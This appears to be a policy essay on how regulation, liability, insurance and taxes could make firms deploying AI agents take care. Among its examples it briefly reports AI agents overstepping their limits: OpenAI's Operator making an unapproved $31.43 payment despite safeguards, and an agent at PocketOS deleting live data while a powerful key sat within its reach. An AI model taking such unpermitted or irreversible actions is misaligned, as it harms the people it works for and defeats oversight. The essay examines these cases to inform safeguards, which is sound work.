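Liability can be cheaper to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must also visit firms that would never have caused an accident. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) develops this point. But the advantage can be small when accidents are huge. If litigation over the $5 billion accident cost $200 million, it would average $200,000 a year under C, while a $100,000 inspection every ten years would average $10,000 a year.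 The saving from liability is much larger for agents that draft newsletters, which hardly need inspecting.

An earlier paper puts the choice into a model. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm that faces only liability chooses the level of care *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and, as before, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care if *q* is below one, just as it does if *y* is below *h*. A regulator doesn't have this problem but can't see each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard *s* for everyone, which minimises

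*s* + *p*(*s*) × *E*(*h*).

*E*(*h*) is the average harm. The standard is too strict for firms that could do little damage and too lax for the most dangerous ones.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than a regulatory standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, but the standard works better when firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time. A firm that can pay only 4% of the harm is well within the range where the standard works better.

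The harm from a single standard depends on how much firms differ. Suppose some firms could cause the $5 billion accident, while others give their agents narrower access and could cause only $500 million of damage. Moving a high-risk firm from C to B gains society $3 million a year, but moving a low-risk firm costs society $0.6 million a year. Requiring B everywhere is therefore worthwhile only if more than one firm in six is high-risk. A rule that applied only to agents with wide access would avoid the loss from moving low-risk firms.

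### What each rule does to the firm's choice

The table compares some possible rules in the worked example, assuming perfect human reviewers and full compliance. The access limit caps the damage from the worst accident at $500 million. Its results exclude the cost of the technical work. The tax equals the expected harm that the firm couldn't pay for.

| Rule | Firm's setting | Net result for the firm, $ million a year | Net result for society, $ million a year |
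|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | 2.30 | −2.5 |
| A person approves every action | A | 0 | 0 |
| A person approves selected actions | B | 1.46 | +0.5 |
| Limit on access | C | 2.30 | +2.0 |
| Tax on risk | B | 0.50 | +0.5 |

A rule that requires approval of every action is better than no rule, but society loses the $0.5 million a year that B is worth. If the reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, the loss is much larger, because C with an automated check would then be far better for society than A.

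A rule that demands B needs a penalty, since the firm earns $0.84 million a year more by secretly using C. If inspectors visit once in ten years and always spot a breach, the fine has to exceed $8.4 million. If they miss half the breaches, it has to exceed $16.8 million, which the firm can still pay.

Fines still fail to deter very small firms. A company with $5 million in assets would gain almost $1 million a year by using C, so even a fine that took everything it owned would deter it only if inspectors came more often than once every five years.

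### Required approvals and limits

A regulator that requires human approval for named actions has to know which actions are dangerous. Deleting a live database is easy to name, but an agent can destroy the same data by overwriting it, so a list of commands will have gaps. The rule could instead cover any change that the firm can't reverse within a day, which would close many of the gaps but rely on the firm's staff to recognise such changes.

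A firm can comply on paper by paying someone to click "yes". Its logs would then show almost no refusals and approvals that took only a second or two, and an inspector could confirm the problem by planting commands that should be refused. A better rule would set a pass mark for that test and let the firm meet it with people, software or both.

Reading a description of a safeguard isn't enough to tell whether it works. OpenAI built safeguards into its agent Operator to stop it from taking irreversible actions, such as payments, without permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts how Operator still spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without asking. An inspector who had only read about the safeguards would probably have approved them.

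Regulators need less information to set limits on access, because they have to know what an agent can reach but not how likely it is to go wrong. In the example, an access limit is better for society than B if it costs less than $1.5 million a year. The firm has no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because even the smaller accident would take everything it owns.

A firm might comply only on paper by giving the agent a key with limited permissions while leaving a more powerful key in a file the agent can read, as happened at PocketOS. An inspector could find this by running a harmless test agent on the firm's systems and recording everything it can open.

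Spending limits work similarly for agents that move money. To set one, the regulator needs to know roughly how much the firm's ordinary business requires. A firm could evade a limit of $100,000 a day per agent by running fifty agents, which could together spend $5 million a day, so the limit should apply to the firm's total as well as to each agent. A cluster of payments just under the limit would be a warning sign.

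### Knight Capital and automatic trading limits

American stockbrokers already have to put automatic limits on their trading software. On 1 August 2012, a software problem at the broker Knight Capital sent four million unintended orders to the market while the firm was trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. A person who noticed the problem after ten minutes would have been too late to prevent a very large loss.

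When Knight's software failed, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. A legal note on Mondaq explains that the rule requires brokers with market access to have controls for erroneous and duplicate orders and for orders above preset credit and capital limits.

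The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that internal emails had given the firm a chance to fix the error. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and it later merged with one of the rivals that had rescued it.

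Knight bore most of this loss itself, so it had a strong incentive to prevent it. Its failure suggests that incentives alone don't guarantee good controls, even at a firm whose business depends on them. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so it can't have added much to that incentive. A regulator who had tested the limits in 2011, perhaps by sending a burst of dummy orders through a copy of the system, could have done much more to prevent the loss.

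The Knight case is weak evidence about the rule's overall effect. Knight was subject to the rule and still lacked working limits, but limits at other brokers may have stopped similar errors. Those errors would not have made the news because blocked orders do no damage. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to count blocked orders, or compare runaway trading at similar brokers before and after 2011. A regulator of AI agents could make this easier by requiring firms to record, from the first day, what their limits block.

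### Permits that widen or narrow

A permit can limit agents' autonomy at first and allow more as the firm builds a safety record. The regulator then doesn't need to know how safe the agents are before issuing the permit, but it has to base the record on evidence that is informative about the risk. Near misses and the results of tests with planted commands are much more informative than a few years without a disaster.

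A permit also gives the regulator a penalty that works on firms with few assets. If a firm with permission for B is caught using C and has to return to A permanently, it loses $1.46 million a year. At 5% interest, that loss has a present value of about $29 million, more than three times the fine required when inspections happen once every ten years.

California used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones on freeways, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo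 Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* says it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. The department therefore acted on warning signs, and it restricted only the kind of driving that had produced them. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, so taking them off every road could have made people less safe. But that overall record is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle freeway construction zones.

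The department had an advantage that a regulator of office software would lack, because anyone can film a car on a freeway. An agent's near miss on a company's server may be visible only to the company. A firm that wants a wider permit could hide such incidents, or give its agents only easy jobs until it gets the permit. The regulator could detect hidden incidents by looking for customer complaints or data recoveries that the firm didn't report. It could detect the use of easy jobs by comparing the jobs the agents did before and after the permit widened.

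### Incident reports and outside audits

A regulator needs little knowledge in advance to require incident reporting, because the reports supply that knowledge. It mainly has to define an incident. Suppose, as in the earlier example of warning cases, that a firm's agents destroy a client's database once in 10 years under C and once in 50 years under B. A single firm learns very little from one year of its own record. But a regulator that receives reports from 1,000 firms would expect about 100 cases a year if they all use C and 20 if they all use B.

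Missing reports can make these figures badly misleading. If firms using C reported only one case in five, they would look exactly like firms using B. Firms could underreport by defining "incident" narrowly or by calling each deletion a routine restoration. The regulator could check their reports against insurance claims and cloud companies' records. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway had its own record of restoring the data.

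A regulator that relies on outside audits can know less about agents, but it has to know whether the auditors are competent and independent. An auditor that overlooks setting C saves the firm up to $0.84 million a year, so firms have reason to look for a lenient one. Warning signs include an auditor that passes every firm and a firm that changes auditors after a bad report. Assigning auditors to firms and repeating some of their audits would reduce the problem.

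The White House has made outside audits part of a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies and President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A meeting on 3 December set the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. The accord has no penalties for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

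Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they settle the standards. That may not matter if the auditors help to write demanding standards, but it lets each company pick an auditor whose views it likes.

The accord applies to developers, so it places no duty on the firm in the worked example. It could still help that firm's victims if audits lead developers to build better automatic checks. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

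### A tax on risk

A tax lets the firm choose its setting but charges it every year for the harm it could never pay for. In the example, the right tax is $0.96 million a year under B and $4.8 million under C. The firm can afford either amount, though C would no longer be profitable.

The regulator has to estimate both the chance of an accident and the damage, which are the hardest things to find out. The estimate can be rough, because the firm chooses B if the tax is anywhere between about 22% and 152% of the right level. Below that range the firm stays at C, and above it the firm goes back to A.

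The tax's main advantage over a rule requiring B is that the regulator doesn't need to know how much each firm saves. Suppose C saves one unusual firm $8 million a year instead of $3 million. C is then worth $2.5 million a year to society and B only $0.5 million. That firm would pay the tax and keep using C, while forcing it to use B would cost society $2 million a year.

A firm could avoid the tax by declaring B and using C, or by giving its riskiest work to a contractor that declares nothing. The regulator could detect the first trick by checking agents' logs, since a firm that really uses B has a stream of approval requests. For the second, it could look for firms whose declared agent work falls while their output doesn't.

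Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the law should use liability in full and add a tax only for harm that would escape a lawsuit, because liability is based on harm that has happened, while a tax is based on a forecast. A tax can similarly fill the gap that liability leaves when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes.

### What the EU and Singapore ask of deployers

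The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on deployers as well as developers. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. It also mentions the danger of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

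Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

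Even then, the Act may not apply to the firm in the worked example. It covers stand-alone systems only if their use is on a list, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and the safety of critical infrastructure. Maintaining ordinary business software isn't on the list, however many businesses an agent doing it could damage. The list is a reasonable guide to where AI might treat a person unfairly, but a poor guide to how far an agent's mistake could spread.

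The maximum fine for a covered deployer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A small company with a turnover of €30 million would therefore pay at most €900,000, roughly what the firm in the example gains from C in one year. A fine of that size would deter the firm only if inspectors came almost every year.

Singapore relies on guidance. Its framework for agents, launched on 22 January 2026, has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The guidance may help a firm that wants to be careful but doesn't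 know how. It can't remove the extra $0.84 million a year that C earns, except by giving courts a clearer idea of what reasonable care means.

### Delay, fixed costs and moving abroad

Regulation is slow, and agents change quickly. The EU's rules for stand-alone systems will start more than three years after the Act became law. A rule issued in July 2026 requiring manual approval of every command would have been out of date in August, when Claude Code made its automated check the default. By contrast, the White House accord's first deadline came three months after signing. The vice president praised this approach of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

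However, moving quickly meant giving up enforcement, and a binding rule doesn't have to name a technology. A requirement to stop 80 of 100 planted commands, or to restore deleted data within a day, would still have applied after the change in August. The regulator would need to replace the planted commands regularly, because firms could otherwise tune their checks to recognise them.

Fixed costs are a problem for small firms. Suppose tests, records and audits cost every firm $0.3 million a year. The firm in the example would still earn $1.16 million under B. A firm one-tenth as large would earn only $0.146 million before these costs, so it would go back to approving everything. Society would lose only $50,000 a year directly, but large firms would gain customers for a reason unrelated to safety, and weaker competition could raise prices.

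The regulator can reduce the burden by supplying a standard set of tests and by exempting agents with narrow access, regardless of the firm's size. A small firm can then avoid the requirements at little cost by restricting its agents' access.

A firm may also move its agents abroad to avoid regulation. A rule that requires B costs the firm $0.84 million a year, equivalent to $16.8 million upfront at 5% interest, and running the software from another country could cost much less. Regulators have more power over activities that are tied to a place, such as Waymo's driving on California's freeways. The ban on driving there also had effects outside the state. Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

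For software, the regulator can place the duty on a company that the agent has to go through. The market access rule does this by regulating brokers, since a trader anywhere in the world needs one to reach an American exchange. A similar rule could require cloud companies to delay the deletion of live data by 48 hours, as Railway now does. This would protect their customers' data from any agent, wherever its deployer is based, but it wouldn't prevent harm that bypasses those companies, such as a payment to the wrong person.

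Each of these objections applies more to some rules than to others. Requiring a delay on deletions, for example, costs little and will stay suitable for much longer than a detailed list of actions that need approval, which is expensive to follow and will soon be wrong.

### Using regulation with liability and insurance

Liability can allow the regulator to set a lower standard. In Shavell's example, the best standard under regulation alone requires each firm to spend about $86 on care. If firms also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and are sued 90% of the time when they cause harm, the best standard falls to $70. Dangerous firms still spend more than that because they might have to pay damages, and the lower standard saves safer firms from spending needlessly. If firms have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard is again $86.

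Insurance makes a rule easier to enforce. If the firm in the worked example has to carry $500 million of cover at a premium that depends on its setting, it earns only $0.44 million a year more at C than at B. With inspections once in ten years, the fine needed to keep the firm at B falls from $8.4 million to $4.4 million. The insurer's own inspections also raise the chance of catching a breach. But the policy must not pay the fine, or the firm would have less reason to obey.

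Liability, insurance and regulation can also interfere with one another. Firms report fewer incidents if victims can use the reports in court. If the law requires human approval, insurers may give a discount for it without testing the reviewers. And a court may treat a firm as careful because it met an outdated standard, even if a better safeguard has become cheap.

Some proposals go further and protect firms that comply with a standard from being sued. Under what Haykel calls the "carrot", a firm gets immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and this immunity lets it be more open about its practices. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that protection can also be justified because the risk of a mistaken verdict can discourage useful activity. They find that compliance should block lawsuits entirely in some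 situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Full protection makes most sense when the activity greatly benefits people who don't pay for it, as with vaccines.

By that reasoning, protection is easier to justify for agents that repair security flaws across the internet than for agents that save their deployer's staff time. But immunity would hardly attract the firm with $200 million, because that firm expects to pay only $0.04 million a year in damages under B. Immunity would be worth $1 million a year to a firm rich enough to pay for the whole accident. The offer therefore appeals most to firms that liability already makes careful.

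Immunity for compliance could also make those firms less careful. Suppose a rich firm at B could halve its accident risk by spending another $0.2 million a year, saving third parties $0.5 million a year. The firm would spend the money if it were fully liable, but with immunity it would have no reason to, and society would lose a net $0.3 million a year. If compliance only halved the damages, the firm would still take the precaution, because it would save $0.25 million a year in damages, more than the precaution costs.

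Reducing damages is a better way than granting immunity to reward most deployers for using a safeguard. The reduction should depend on whether the safeguard passed a recent test, not on a certificate showing that the firm once had it. Shavell notes that complying with regulations generally isn't a defence against liability. Where a legislature does grant immunity, victims will need another source of compensation, such as the no-fault schemes that Haykel discusses.

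Protecting incident reports is a smaller and less risky step. A legislature could bar victims from using a firm's report as evidence but still let them prove the same facts from the firm's logs. The firm would still have to pay for the harm, and other firms could learn about the danger before the case reached court.
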